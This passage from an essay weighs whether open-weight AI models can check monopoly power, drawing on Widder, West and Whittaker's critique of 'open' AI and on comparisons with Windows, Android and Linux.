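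In one respect, open-weight models have better prospects than the history of software suggests. Windows kept its hold on the desktop largely because people's other programs depended on it. Most language models take in text and return text, so replacing one is often easier, as DoorDash's answers to investigators suggest. A leading AI developer may therefore find it harder than Microsoft did to keep customers who want to leave.

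### Widder, West and Whittaker's criticism

Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argue that people often call AI "open" as marketing, and mix up ideas from open-source software and open science. Their main reason for thinking the comparison with software misleading is that AI depends on "specialized and costly resources" that a few large technology companies hold (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Widder et al. accept that outsiders can study, reuse and adapt the most open models. But in their view, only rich companies can build such models from scratch or run them for large numbers of people, so openness alone will not spread power.

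*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, the version published in *Nature* in 2024, adds that powerful groups use claims about openness to influence policy. Some say that open AI benefits innovation and democracy, and others that it endangers safety. Both kinds of claim appeared in American lobbying in 2026.

Android strongly supports their argument, since Google kept control of a system whose code anyone could copy. But open-source software has always depended on a small group too. *Papers We Love (FOSS Edition)* cites Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that 5 per cent of developers create 96 per cent of the value to users. Large companies employ many of the people who write Linux, yet Linux still took most of the server market from Microsoft. So an open product can limit a monopolist even if rich companies pay for it, provided those companies are the monopolist's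 rivals.

Events since 2023 count partly against Widder and colleagues' argument. Moonshot and Z.ai began as start-ups, and their models have come within months of the frontier. But both have relied on American chips in data centres they do not own, the kind of dependence the paper describes.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) suggest a way to make the disagreement more precise. They argue that AI systems are too complex to divide into open and closed, and that it makes more sense to ask what each published part lets people do. A customer who wants to escape a price rise needs the weights, a licence that lets hosts compete and a host with spare chips, but the training data would make little difference. A group that wants to build the next base model needs the data, the code and the money for a large training run. Widder and colleagues' criticism is convincing about that group, but much less so about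 the customer.
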